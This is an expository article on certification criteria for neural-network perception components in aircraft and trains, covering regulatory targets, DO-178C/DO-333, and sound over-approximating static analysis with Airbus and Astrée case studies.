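# Acceptance criteria for certifying learned perception components in safety-critical vehicles

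## How vehicles are certified and where learned perception fits

Certification is a public authority's examination of a vehicle's design to confirm that it meets the safety rules for its kind. Airlines may not fly a new type of airliner, and railways may not run a new type of train, until it has been certified. Manufacturers now want to use neural networks in these vehicles to find runways, signs and obstacles in camera images. A neural network is a mathematical function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer tunes on example images until the outputs match the answers people supplied. Certification practice was developed for equipment that engineers describe in writing before they build it. Nobody can describe a neural network's inner workings that way, so authorities have to decide what other evidence would justify approving one.

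The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so in the European Union. Each issues a type certificate for a design, which covers every aircraft built to that design. In European rail, the EU Agency for Railways authorises vehicles that will run in more than one member state. For a vehicle that will run in only one, the manufacturer may apply to either the Agency or the national safety authority. Independent assessors hired by the manufacturer do much of the detailed checking. They examine the design and its risk assessment, and the authorising body relies on their reports when it decides.

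### Laws, standards and means of compliance

The main US regulation on equipment in large aeroplanes is section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It requires manufacturers to design their systems so that any catastrophic failure is "extremely improbable" and never results from a single fault. It doesn't specify how to show this, and most of the method comes from standards written by committees of engineers. These standards have no legal force of their own. The main one for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the American body RTCA published in 2011. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the equivalent ED-12C.

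A means of compliance is a method, often a published standard, that an authority accepts for showing that a legal requirement is met. The FAA accepts DO-178C in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), and EASA accepts ED-12C in the parallel *AMC 20-115D* (2017). Neither method is compulsory, but an applicant who chooses the FAA's must follow it in all applicable respects, and one who wants to use a different method in Europe must convince EASA that it gives an equivalent level of software safety.

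In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA expects existing law to be adequate for neural networks that no longer change once in service, because the law requires only that equipment perform its intended function and that the designer keep the effects of failures acceptable. It considers the existing guidance on software and complex hardware inadequate for these networks, so the gap is in the means of compliance. A manufacturer may propose a new criterion at any time, but persuading the authority that it is a good one is the hard part.

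### Severity and hourly targets

Safety engineers begin by listing failure conditions for the whole aircraft, meaning harmful states that one or more failures or errors can cause. They grade each condition by its worst credible effect. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the agency's guidance on section 25.1309, has five grades and gives a frequency range for all but the mildest. The last column of the table below gives the matching design assurance level (DAL), which sets how rigorously developers must build and check the function.

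| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³, for reference only | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Crew too burdened to work reliably, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B |
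| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |

The probability is an average over all aircraft of a type and their whole working lives. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly 90 million hours in total. Over those hours, a failure condition whose probability is exactly at the catastrophic limit would have about a 9% chance of happening at least once.

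The figure of 10⁻⁹ is based on rough estimates. In the 1960s the British authority certifying Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. It estimated that a tenth of these came from the design of aircraft systems, which gave a ceiling of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such causes. Checking every hazard against a shared total proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The FAA has kept the number because aircraft that meet it, along with the other requirements, have proved acceptably safe in service. It applies the targets only to "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard, and does not accept a calculated 10⁻⁹ as sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

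Rail engineers work with a tolerable hazard rate, the highest frequency, usually per hour, at which a given hazard may occur. They can settle what is tolerable in several ways, including comparison with a system already in use. From the rate they read off a safety integrity level (SIL), the rail grade for the rigour that a safety function needs. The European standard EN 50129 sets the bands:

| Safety integrity level | Tolerable hazard rate per hour |
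|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

### Rates for hardware, rigour for software

Hourly failure rates suit parts that wear out or break at random. A laboratory can run thousands of identical relays and count the failures. Engineers can then combine the rates. If each of two independent computers fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail during the same one-hour flight about once in ten billion flights.

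A software fault, by contrast, is a design fault. It has been present since somebody wrote the wrong line or the wrong requirement, and it produces the same wrong result whenever the triggering input arrives. Every copy of the program has the fault, so running the same program on a second computer gives no protection against it. The FAA defines an error as a mistake, for instance in requirements, design or implementation, and a failure as an event after which a part no longer works as intended. Errors may cause failures, but the FAA does not count them as failures.

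A faulty program does have a failure rate, because the inputs that trigger its faults arrive with some frequency. But nobody knows which faults remain or how often their triggers will occur, and the FAA regards exhaustive testing of a complex system as impossible or impractical. The agency therefore relies on development assurance, which is planned and systematic work to find and correct errors, with a rigour that depends on the severity of their possible effects. A team whose software could contribute to a catastrophic failure condition works to level A and must produce more evidence than a team at level D. For example, the design description and source code form part of the approved design at the higher levels but not at D. The level assigned to a single piece of software or hardware is called an item design assurance level (IDAL).

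A level is therefore a judgement about effort. Nobody has confirmed by measurement that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours, and the standard does not depend on anyone doing so. A SIL combines the two approaches, since the hardware must meet the rate and the software developers must use methods suited to the level.

### Learned perception components

A learned perception component is a part of a vehicle system that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, using a model that developers train on examples and then freeze, so that its weights stay fixed in service. The FAA calls such a model "learned" AI, as opposed to "learning" AI, which keeps adjusting itself during operation. Engineers can examine a frozen model once, before release. Developers may still collect images in service and train a better version, but that version needs its own safety assurance.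 A model that keeps learning has no single version to examine, and the FAA treats this as a research problem. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning likewise covers only models that are frozen at the time of approval.

A frozen model normally gives the same output whenever it receives the same image, so its mistakes are closer to design faults than to random hardware failures, and all copies share them. Yet developers measure these mistakes as a frequency, by running the model on a few thousand test images and counting the wrong answers. Conventional software practice is poorly suited to a component that its developers expect to be wrong some of the time.

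Part of the remedy is to define the component's operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions, such as weather, light, speed and location, for which developers design it. In EASA's scheme, the ODD guides the choice of training data and, later, the monitoring of data in service. EASA gives no further guidance on how to define an ODD, so *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, proposes a tabular format.

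### A runway detector and a freight train

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually concrete ODD for a camera used to detect runways during a landing approach. It covers the approach from 6,000 to 280 metres before the runway threshold. The aircraft must be within 3 degrees of the runway's line and on a descent path between 1.8 and 5.2 degrees. It may bank by up to 30 degrees at the far end but only 10 degrees over the last 2,500 metres. The runway must have the row of white stripes that marks the threshold of a major runway, and the weather must be ideal.

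That last condition reflects the available images more than airline operations, since some of the image sources cannot show night or bad weather. Even the geometric limits are slightly imprecise, because the sources place the same runway a few metres apart. An aircraft position near the edge of the ODD can therefore be inside it in one source and outside it in another.

The detector is the first of three stages. It draws a box around the runway, a second stage finds the runway's corners inside the box, and a third calculates the aircraft's position from the corners. At an assumed rate of 10 images a second, the detector processes 36,000 an hour. An airliner at 70 metres a second covers the approach in about 80 seconds, so the detector processes about 800 images per landing. The severity of a wrong box depends on how the box is used. It might count as minor or major on a display for pilots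 who can see the runway themselves, but it could be catastrophic if an autopilot had no other source of position close to the ground. EASA does not at first intend to accept learned items at levels A and B.

The second example comes from rail. Driverless trains have run for decades on closed lines, where platform doors and fenced tracks keep people and objects away. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) study a freight train on the open network at GoA 4, the highest grade of railway automation, with no driver or other staff aboard. Its top speed is 120 km/h because nobody has published reliable failure figures for camera-based detection on faster trains. The hazard is an output of "no obstacle" when there is one. The opposite error stops the train unnecessarily, which is expensive but not part of this hazard.

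Gleirscher and colleagues adopt a tolerable hazard rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit of SIL 3, reasoning that a freight train colliding with an obstacle endangers fewer people than a passenger train would. They take the figure from earlier research. The European rail standards they consulted covered neither learned functions nor this degree of automation, but the researchers expect any official figure to be no stricter.

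In their calculation, they treat ordinary programs in the usual way, assuming that no design faults remain because the developers will work to SIL 4. These programs therefore add nothing to the hazard rate. For image recognition, they instead estimate the probability that the trained network still misses some kind of obstacle, and include it in the hazard rate.

### The missing requirement

In conventional development, engineers break each requirement into smaller ones until a programmer can write code for each, and reviewers can trace any line of code back to the requirement behind it. This is easy for an altitude warning. The requirement "Sound the alarm below 500 feet" becomes a comparison between two numbers, which a tester can check at 499 and 501 feet.

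No written requirement for "find the runway" specifies, pixel by pixel, which combinations of the roughly three million numbers in a colour image show a runway. With the image size and field of view in *LARD 2.0*, a runway 45 metres wide is about 7 pixels across from 6,000 metres away and more than 140 from 280 metres. It may be pale concrete or dark asphalt, wet, patched, or crossed by another runway. The ODD does not specify the combinations either, because it describes where the aircraft is and what the weather is like, not what the camera will record.

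The FAA puts the break at this point. Engineers can still write the upper-level requirement, but they cannot derive lower-level requirements from it, and the trained network takes the place of those lower-level requirements. They can check that the onboard computer carries out the network's arithmetic correctly, but they cannot establish by tracing the code whether that arithmetic finds runways. The usual measure of test thoroughness for conventional software, how much of the program the tests have exercised, fails as well. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons of a network to some degree, so a single test image can score 100%.

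## What sound, complete and exact analysis mean

Engineers can also check a program without running it by using a static analyser, a second program that reads the first and calculates what it could do. Aircraft manufacturers already use such tools on flight-control software. The theory behind them is the source of the rule that a proof may overstate a program's behaviour but never understate it.

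Let R be the set of all behaviours a system can show. For a program, a behaviour can be as simple as the values of all its variables at one moment. Let B be the set of bad behaviours, such as being about to divide by zero. The system is safe if R and B have no member in common. R is usually too large or too irregular to list, so the analyser computes an over-approximation, R#, which contains all of R and is easier to describe.

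If R# and B do not overlap, the system is safe, because R# contains everything in R. If they do overlap, the answer is "unknown". The overlap may include behaviour in R, which would be a real fault, or only behaviour in R# that is not in R, which would be a false alarm. Miné (2017), in *Tutorial on Static Inference of Numeric Invariants by Abstract Interpretation*, calls such a result inconclusive.

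Testing, by contrast, under-approximates R because a set of tests covers only part of it. A test that ends in B reveals a real fault, but even if every test passes, the untested part of R may still overlap B.

| Method | Set examined | No overlap with B | Overlap with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Part of R | Unknown | Unsafe |
| Sound analysis | All of R, possibly more | Safe | Unknown |
| Exact analysis | R itself | Safe | Unsafe |

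An analysis is sound if it never reports a false property as true, which is also the definition in DO-333, the supplement to DO-178C on mathematical proof. It is complete if it proves every true property, given enough time and memory. An exact analysis is both sound and complete. An analyser is exact for every B only if the R# it computes equals R. If R# contained even one extra behaviour, the analyser would fail to prove a safe system safe when B consisted of that behaviour alone. For a particular B, a larger R# can be good enough, because extra behaviours matter only if they are in B.

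All of this requires someone to write down B. That is easy for division by zero or numerical overflow, which are errors in almost any program, but much harder for an error like "the box is not around the runway".

Authors use these words differently. Secure coding guidance from the Software Engineering Institute calls a tool complete if it finds all violations and sound if it raises no false alarms, the reverse of the usage here. In *Soundness and Completeness*, the software engineer Bertrand Meyer traces much of the confusion to people not saying which outcome they count as a violation. Suppose an analyser wrongly labels some code as unreachable. If its job is to warn programmers about untidy code, it has raised a false alarm and is incomplete. If a compiler deletes the code because of that label, the same mistake makes the analysis unsound. In what follows, the property to prove is always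 the absence of bad behaviour, so a false alarm means that the analyser wrongly reports possible bad behaviour, not that a train's camera reports an obstacle that is not there.

### A false warning of division by zero

Suppose a program reads a number x between −1 and 1, computes d = (x − x) + 1, and then divides by d. The true value of d is always 1, so the division is safe.

One of the simplest analysers uses interval arithmetic, which keeps a lowest and a highest possible value for each quantity. To subtract one interval from another, it takes the lowest value of the first minus the highest of the second, and then the highest of the first minus the lowest of the second:

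- x lies in [−1, 1]
- x − x lies in [−1 − 1, 1 − (−1)] = [−2, 2]
- d = (x − x) + 1 lies in [−1, 3]

The last interval contains 0, so the analyser warns of a division by zero that cannot happen.

The subtraction rule is as good as it can be. If the program had computed (x − y) + 1, with y a separate number between −1 and 1, the interval [−1, 3] would be exactly right and the warning would be justified, because x = −1 and y = 0 give d = 0. The analyser loses precision because it stores only a range for each quantity, not how quantities are related, so it treats the two occurrences of x as if they could differ. Miné uses almost the same example to show that an analysis can lose precision even when every operation in it is the best available.

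Affine arithmetic removes this false alarm. It writes x as 0 + 1·e, where e is an unknown number between −1 and 1. Then x − x is (0 − 0) + (1 − 1)·e, which is 0, so d is 1. In the version with y, the second number gets its own unknown, f. Since e and f do not cancel, d is e − f + 1, and the warning correctly remains.

Another remedy is to split the input range into pieces and analyse each one separately. If x lies in a piece of width w, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −w and w. Two pieces of width 1 are not enough, because the analysis then bounds d by [0, 2]. With four pieces of width ½, the bound is [0.5, 1.5] for each piece, and the warning disappears. But a program with ten inputs, each split into four pieces, needs about a million separate analyses.

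Tracking relations between variables also takes a lot of computation. In *Static Analysis and Verification of Aerospace Software by Abstract Interpretation*, Bertrane, Cousot and colleagues describe how Astrée, an analyser they developed for flight-control programs, limits this computation. With intervals, the computation per operation grows at most in proportion to the number of variables. Astrée also uses "octagons", which record limits on the sum or difference of two variables, and the time they take grows with the cube of the number of variables. General linear relations among many variables require exponential computation, and Astrée does not use them. Cubic growth is still too much for a program with 10,000 variables, so Astrée applies octagons only within small groups of variables that the program uses together.

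### Abstract interpretation

Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation, the general theory of such approximations, in 1977. The analyser goes through the program much as a computer would, but uses descriptions such as "between −1 and 1" in place of actual values. For each instruction it needs a matching operation on descriptions, whose result must cover everything the instruction could produce from any value covered by the input description. If each step meets this condition, so does the whole chain, and the final description covers R.

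Completeness is harder to achieve than soundness. For example, doubling a number that is either 0 or 1 gives 0 or 2, but the smallest interval that holds both also contains 1. *Elusive but Coverable* (2026), a paper on the theory of completeness, describes soundness as built into abstract interpretation and completeness as rare, and treats an analysis with no loss of precision as an ideal limiting case.

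Loops need an extra technique, because a program may repeat one indefinitely. Suppose a loop starts with x = 1 and adds 2 on each pass while x is below 100. An analyser that followed every pass would compute the ranges [1, 1], [1, 3], [1, 5] and so on, and it would never finish on a loop without a limit. So when the upper bound keeps rising, the analyser sets it to infinity, which is certainly high enough. It then goes through the loop once more and uses the condition "below 100" to reduce the range at the start of each pass to [1, 99]. The true values are the odd numbers from 1 to 99, and the extra even numbers in the range matter only if one of them would cause a fault.

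### Undecidable problems and expensive ones

No automatic analyser can always finish and be exact for all programs. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the run will ever end. In the early 1950s, Henry Rice generalised the result to every property of what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks, that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide such a property correctly for all programs.

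No analyser that always finishes can be exact for division by zero. Given any program that contains no division, we can add a division by zero after its last line. The new program divides by zero if and only if the original one ends. An exact analyser that always finished could therefore be used to determine whether any such program ends, which Turing showed to be impossible.

Every verification method has to give something up, and Miné classifies the methods by what that is. Deductive methods need people to guide the proof, so they are not fully automatic. Model checking is limited to systems simple enough to decide, often ones with finitely many states. Static analysis by abstract interpretation is automatic and sound but can raise false alarms. The theorem rules out only a method that gives exact answers for every program. An analyser could still give exact answers for many programs, or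 for all the programs that a particular manufacturer writes.

Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle an analyser could examine all of them. But ten 32-bit variables can take about 2 × 10⁹⁶ combinations of values, too many for any computer to examine one by one.

Verifying a frozen neural network is a decidable problem, because the network performs a fixed number of operations on each image and there are only finitely many images. If each of the three million numbers in a colour image can take 256 values, the number of possible images has about seven million digits. Neural network verifiers are therefore limited by the amount of computation they need, which a better algorithm can reduce. No algorithm can solve every case of an undecidable problem.

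### Hard cases

Bounded model checking examines every possible run of a program, but only up to a fixed number of steps. *Embedded software verification by abstract interpretation* (Cousot, 2010) classes it with testing as unsound, because a fault may appear after the last step checked. Yannis Smaragdakis, a computer scientist at the University of Athens, calls an analysis sound if whatever it claims is true. By that definition, a check of 1,000 steps is sound if the user concludes only that no fault occurs in those steps, but unsound if the user concludes that no fault ever occurs.

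The gap can be large in an aircraft. The flight-control programs that Bertrane and colleagues analysed repeat a cycle every hundredth of a second for up to ten hours, or 3.6 million times. The first 1,000 cycles take only ten seconds. Some faults build up slowly. If rounding lets a value grow by one part in ten million per cycle, it grows by 0.01% after 1,000 cycles and by 43% after ten hours.

Astrée is sound only under stated assumptions. Its users specify how the processor stores numbers and what range each sensor reading can have, and the analysis assumes that both are correct. If a user enters a range of −20 to 20 degrees and a broken sensor delivers 500, the proof does not cover what happens next. *Static Analysis Under Non-Deterministic Program Assumptions* (2026) formally defines this kind of guarantee as a computed result that covers every behaviour of the program in which the chosen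 assumptions hold. A verdict of "safe" therefore depends on the assumptions, which somebody has to check by other means. A user can sometimes avoid the problem by entering every value that the hardware register could hold, but this produces more false alarms.

A less obvious assumption concerns errors with unpredictable consequences, such as writing to the wrong part of memory. Astrée reports the error and then analyzes only the runs in which it did not occur, so it may miss later faults in the other runs. If Astrée raises no alarms at all, it has not missed any faults for this reason.

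An exact analysis can also be wrong about the real system, because it is exact only for a model. Suppose a program computes r = (x + a) − (x − a) with x = 10³⁸ and a = 10²¹, then divides by r. In real-number arithmetic r is 2a, so an analysis that is exact for real numbers would report that the division is safe. But single-precision numbers near 10³⁸ are about 10³¹ apart, so adding or subtracting 10²¹ leaves x unchanged. The computer gets r = 0, as Cousot shows with a very similar program, and the division fails. Astrée accounts for rounding by moving every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which keeps it sound for the actual arithmetic.

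The same weakness affects proofs about neural networks. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes networks built to detect the order and precision of the computer's arithmetic and change their output accordingly. All the verifiers tested were vulnerable. Because these networks were designed to fool verifiers, the result does not show how often such errors occur in ordinary networks, but it shows that a proof that assumes real-number arithmetic can fail to hold for the deployed network.

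An analysis at the other extreme returns "any value is possible" for every question. It is sound because it never reports a false property as true, but it proves nothing of interest. Miné lists such answers as a legitimate fallback for instructions that an analyser cannot handle precisely. A regulator therefore has reason to believe a proof from a sound tool, but soundness alone is no reason to expect that the tool will produce one.

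### What each kind of error costs

If an unsound analysis declares a faulty program safe, the program is certified and enters service with the fault. The first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 40 seconds into its flight in June 1996 because of a missed overflow. In software reused from Ariane 4, a number became too large for the space reserved for it. The rocket carried no crew, but an airliner with a similar fault would carry hundreds of people. *Static analysis by abstract interpretation* (Miné, 2013) reports that a commercial static analyser detected the Ariane fault in the late 1990s.

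False alarms take engineering time to clear. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* estimates that clearing a 5% rate of false alarms by hand, on a program of a few hundred thousand lines, would take several person-years. Meyer thinks missed errors are worse in principle, but warns that "false alarms kill an analyzer" because people stop reading the results. They may then overlook a real fault that the tool reported among many false ones.

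Engineers have some ways of checking whether an alarm is real without reading the whole program. *Model Checking as Program Verification by Abstract Interpretation (Extended Version)* (2025) combines over-approximation with under-approximation, because over-approximation alone cannot distinguish real counterexamples from spurious ones. An analyser can also work backwards from the suspected fault. For example, a program might divide by the absolute value of x only after checking that x is not 0. If the analyser represents x as an interval from −10 to 10, it cannot exclude 0, so it raises an alarm. Working back from the division, it finds that the fault would require x = 0, which the check has already ruled out, so it can withdraw the alarm.

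The most successful remedy so far has been to design the analyser for one kind of program. Bertrane and colleagues spent three years developing Astrée and fitting it to a first family of flight-control programs, adding methods for the calculations these programs contain. On that family and a second one, with programs of 100,000 to a million lines, the analysis took 2 to 53 hours and raised no false alarms. It proved the absence of errors such as overflow and division by zero, but not that the aircraft flies correctly.

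If no refinement removes an alarm, the developers may have to change a program that was already safe. In the division example, they could add a check that d is not 0 or replace x − x with 0. A larger design may have no such easy fix, and the manufacturer then has to abandon it or persuade the authority with another kind of evidence.

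## How aerospace software standards treat over-approximation

DO-178C lists objectives for the developer to meet and leaves the choice of technique largely open. A proof receives certification credit only if it meets one of those objectives. Credit means that the proof can replace evidence the developer would otherwise have to produce. Under the supplement DO-333, the analysis behind the proof must also be sound, but it need not be complete.

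### Reviews, analyses and tests

Under DO-178C, developers turn the system requirements into high-level software requirements, then into low-level requirements and an architecture, then source code, and finally executable object code, the binary instructions the aircraft's computer runs. Verification checks the output of each step against its input. *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (Brown, Delseny and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes three verification methods. A review is a qualitative judgement by a person, an analysis gives a result that somebody else can repeat, and a test runs the program. Developers review and analyse the requirements, architecture and source code, and they test the object code.

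Developers derive the tests from the requirements and include abnormal inputs as well as normal ones. To show that they have tested enough, they must check that every requirement has a test and measure structural coverage, the share of the code's structure that the tests have exercised. At level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For the decision "landing gear down and speed below 200 knots", three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, and one with each condition false while the other is true. If no test reaches a piece of code, a test or requirement may be missing, or the code may be unnecessary.

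AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards* quotes the standard's admission that testing "cannot show the absence of errors". The claim is correct, though AbsInt has a commercial interest in it because it sells Astrée and other analysers.

The previous edition, DO-178B, published in 1992, mentioned formal methods only as an alternative that an applicant could try to justify. According to Joyce (2011), in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, Airbus obtained credit for proofs on the A380 under that edition, though apparently with some difficulty. In 2005 the committee revising the standard set up a subgroup on formal methods, with members from manufacturers, research laboratories, the FAA and EASA. Joyce, Brown and Brown's co-authors all belonged to it. The subgroup's work became DO-333, which RTCA published with DO-178C in 2011.

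### The conditions for credit

DO-333 defines a formal method as a formal model combined with a formal analysis. A model is formal if its notation has an unambiguous, mathematically defined form and meaning. Both source code and object code can be formal models. The analysis counts as formal only if it is sound.

The standards set no matching condition for completeness. Brown and colleagues accept that a proof can sometimes be impossible to construct and that a model checker may run out of capacity. A developer whose tool cannot prove a true property gets no credit for it and has to use a review, a test or a better analysis.

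Formal models usually leave out detail, so a proof about a model applies to the real requirement, design or code only if the model is a conservative representation, meaning that whatever is true of the model is also true of what it represents. The draft that Joyce quotes allows for "pessimistic results but never unsound ones". An over-approximation includes every behaviour of the real item and possibly others. It is therefore conservative for statements that something never happens, but not for statements that something can happen, because that behaviour may exist only in the model.

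Joyce gives the example of a controller that switches electrical power on and off in response to three inputs, x, y and z. An engineer wants a simpler model without y. One candidate implies that after z the power stays off until the next x. This is false of the real controller, because y can also switch the power on, so the model is not conservative. Another candidate doesn't imply this, but it still implies that the power stays on after x until the next z. That is true of the real controller, and a developer can use the model to prove it.

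Developers must also describe and justify every assumption, such as those about the target computer or the range of the input data. If they have translated an English requirement into logic, a review or analysis must show that the translation is conservative. Brown and colleagues warn that this may be hard when the logic differs greatly from the English. Joyce thought it was unclear what an authority should accept as evidence that a model is conservative, or as evidence of soundness.

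*Formal Methods and DO-178C* (Cofer, 2012) sketches how a developer could answer these points, with the example of Rockwell Collins software that manages the windows on a cockpit display. Engineers wrote the requirements in English, translated them into 563 logical properties and had independent reviewers compare the two versions. Cofer cites published definitions of the notation and published proofs that the algorithms are sound. A model checker then checked the design models, the largest of which had about 10³⁷ possible states, against the properties, and the team found 98 errors. The source code still went through conventional tests.

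### When proof replaces tests

Structural coverage does not apply to a proof, because a proof has no test cases. DO-333 replaces it with four other activities, and Airbus has carried out all four for unit proof, which it uses instead of testing C functions one at a time. In unit proof, an engineer writes a function's low-level requirements in logic and then writes the function, and a theorem prover tries to show that the function meets the requirements for all inputs. The table is based on Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*.

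| Activity | What the developer must show | Evidence from Airbus |
|---|---|---|
| Cover each requirement | The proof includes every case, and its assumptions hold | Exhaustive proof of each property, and a check of each assumption |
| Complete the requirements | Every input condition has a required output, and every output has stated input conditions | Proof that the requirements cover all inputs, and manual review of each output |
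| Find unintended data flow | Outputs depend only on the intended inputs | Comparison of data flow in the code with the design |
| Find extraneous code | All code serves a requirement | The proofs above, and independent manual review for unreachable code |

For the second row, a tool can find a gap in the cases that a set of requirements distinguishes, but Moy and Ledinot say that formal methods cannot detect every missing requirement. A developer who cannot demonstrate completeness must return to structural coverage.

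Developers also cannot add together the coverage from proving some of a component's low-level requirements and testing the others. If they use any low-level testing for a component, the whole component needs the usual test coverage analysis. The subgroup knew of no practical way to combine the two measures. Joyce worried that some developers would therefore end up doing almost as much testing as before.

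Most functional proofs are about source code, but the aircraft runs object code, so a compiler error could mean that a proof doesn't apply to the code that runs. DO-333 requires developers to show that the properties they proved still hold after compilation. Airbus examines the object code and the effects of the compiler's settings. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, 2009) describes two stronger methods: a compiler that has been proved correct and a separate program that checks each translation.

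Some tests on the target computer remain compulsory no matter how much the developer has proved. They must show that the software and hardware work together, and AbsInt says they must address problems such as brief hardware faults and wrongly handled interrupts. Souyris and colleagues add that long test campaigns also reveal hardware defects, which is useful because manufacturers often develop a new aircraft's flight-control computers almost from scratch along with the software.

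### Qualifying the tools

A developer who relies on a tool instead of checking its results by hand has to qualify it, which means showing that it is dependable enough for that use. The companion document DO-330 covers this process. Tools fall into three categories. Code generators are in the strictest because they can put an error into the aircraft. Verification tools can only miss an existing error, so they are in the least strict category, or in the intermediate one if their results also justify skipping other checks. The category and the software level together determine which of five tool qualification levels applies, and so how much evidence is needed. Rail standards classify tools by a similar distinction.

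The concern with a verification tool is that it may miss an error, because the team may have dropped the tests that would have caught it. False alarms don't create false confidence, so their number matters greatly to the manufacturer buying the tool but much less to the certification authority.

Airbus qualified three tools under DO-178B by testing that each gave the expected results on representative cases. As with any testing, a tool may still go wrong on an untested case. DO-333 also requires a justification that the method is sound, but a programmer can still make mistakes when implementing it.

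NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* explains that formal tools had rarely gone through qualification, so the agency paid for trials between 2014 and 2016. Kestrel Technology, working with Honeywell and another firm, simulated qualification for Java PathFinder, a model checker, and CodeHawk, an abstract interpretation engine. Rockwell Collins did the same for the model checker Kind 2. The trials produced sample documents for applicants and authorities, but no authority approved the tools as a result.

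### What Airbus and others have done

Airbus began moving formal tools from research into its software teams in 2001. By 2009 it was using three of them for certification credit, and a fourth, Astrée, was still under validation.

| Tool | What it establishes | Cost of its imprecision | Use at Airbus in 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caveat | A C function meets its low-level requirements | Engineers must help with some proofs | Qualified, replaces unit tests |
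| aiT | Upper bound on execution time | The bound may be too high | Qualified, used for credit |
| Stackanalyzer | Upper bound on stack memory | The bound may be too high | Qualified, used for credit |
| Astrée | No run-time errors, such as overflow | False alarms | Under validation |

Worst-case execution time is the longest that a task can take on its actual processor. In the most critical flight software, engineers fix the order and timing of tasks in advance, so every task has to finish within its slot. To bound the time, the tool aiT analyses the binary program together with a model of the processor and its memory controller. Suppose a task has a slot of 10 milliseconds and a true worst case of 7 milliseconds. A bound of 8.5 milliseconds proves that the task will finish in time, but if the bound is 10.5, the team has to find a tighter one or shorten the task. Tests might give a maximum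 of 6.8 milliseconds, which is too low because they did not include the slowest run.

The stack is the memory that a task uses for temporary data. Engineers set its size when they build the program, and a task that needs more will overflow it. StackAnalyzer calculates an upper limit on the task's stack use, so engineers know how much memory to reserve.

Airbus has used unit proof in place of some testing on the A380, the A350 and the military A400M. Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, particularly in maintenance, because engineers can rerun the proofs automatically after a change. They say Airbus did not regard its analyses of timing, stack use and run-time errors as alternatives to testing.

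Dassault has experimented with proving properties of how the flight-control software of its Falcon jets handles abnormal inputs. Abstract interpretation proved about 85% of a few hundred properties, and deductive proof dealt with the rest. Setting up the analysis took about a person-month, and it then saved roughly a person-month of manual analysis on each new release. Dassault had never checked these properties by testing.

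*The Astrée Static Analyzer*, from the École normale supérieure in Paris, describes how Astrée proved in November 2003 that the A340's primary flight-control software had no run-time errors. The analysis of the 132,000-line program took 80 minutes. Astrée later analysed the A380's fly-by-wire code, according to the IEEE Control Systems Society (2019).

The 80 minutes do not include the work of removing false alarms. Delmas and Souyris describe that work in *Astrée* (2007) for an Airbus control program of about 200,000 lines. Each run took about six hours, and the first produced 467 alarms. Many came from a routine for which Astrée widened its ranges too often. The users could not fix this themselves, so Astrée's developers added an option, after which 327 alarms remained.

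Many of these came from a function that divides by the difference between two neighbouring entries in a table. In the case the engineers examined, neighbouring entries always differed by more than 1. But Astrée had combined all the possible positions in the table, which discarded the information about which entries were neighbours, much as interval arithmetic discards the fact that both terms in x − x are the same. When the engineers configured it to analyse each position separately, the total fell to 11.

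At least one of the 11 alarms pointed to a real error. The program checked that two input values were each at least 25, then read them again to divide by their sum. An input can change between readings, so the sum could be zero. *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* (Souyris and Delmas, 2007) describes another true alarm, about a constant too large for its variable. Most compilers would have handled it as the programmer intended, but the C standard does not guarantee the result. The engineers eventually reached zero alarms.

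In 2012, NASA commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to show applicants and authorities what evidence under DO-333 could look like. NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* apply theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to the same two-channel flight guidance system. Because they focus on the verification objectives and are not a complete certification effort, the Airbus projects are better evidence of what authorities will accept.

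### The safe-direction argument

The argument for accepting an over-approximation starts with a requirement that sets a limit, such as 10 milliseconds. A sound analysis gives a bound that no real run can exceed, so if the bound is within the limit, every real run is too. Any error in the bound is an overestimate, which means that the aircraft performs better than the proof suggests and the manufacturer is left with unused processor time or extra engineering work. This reasoning is valid, but somebody has to check its premises outside the mathematics.

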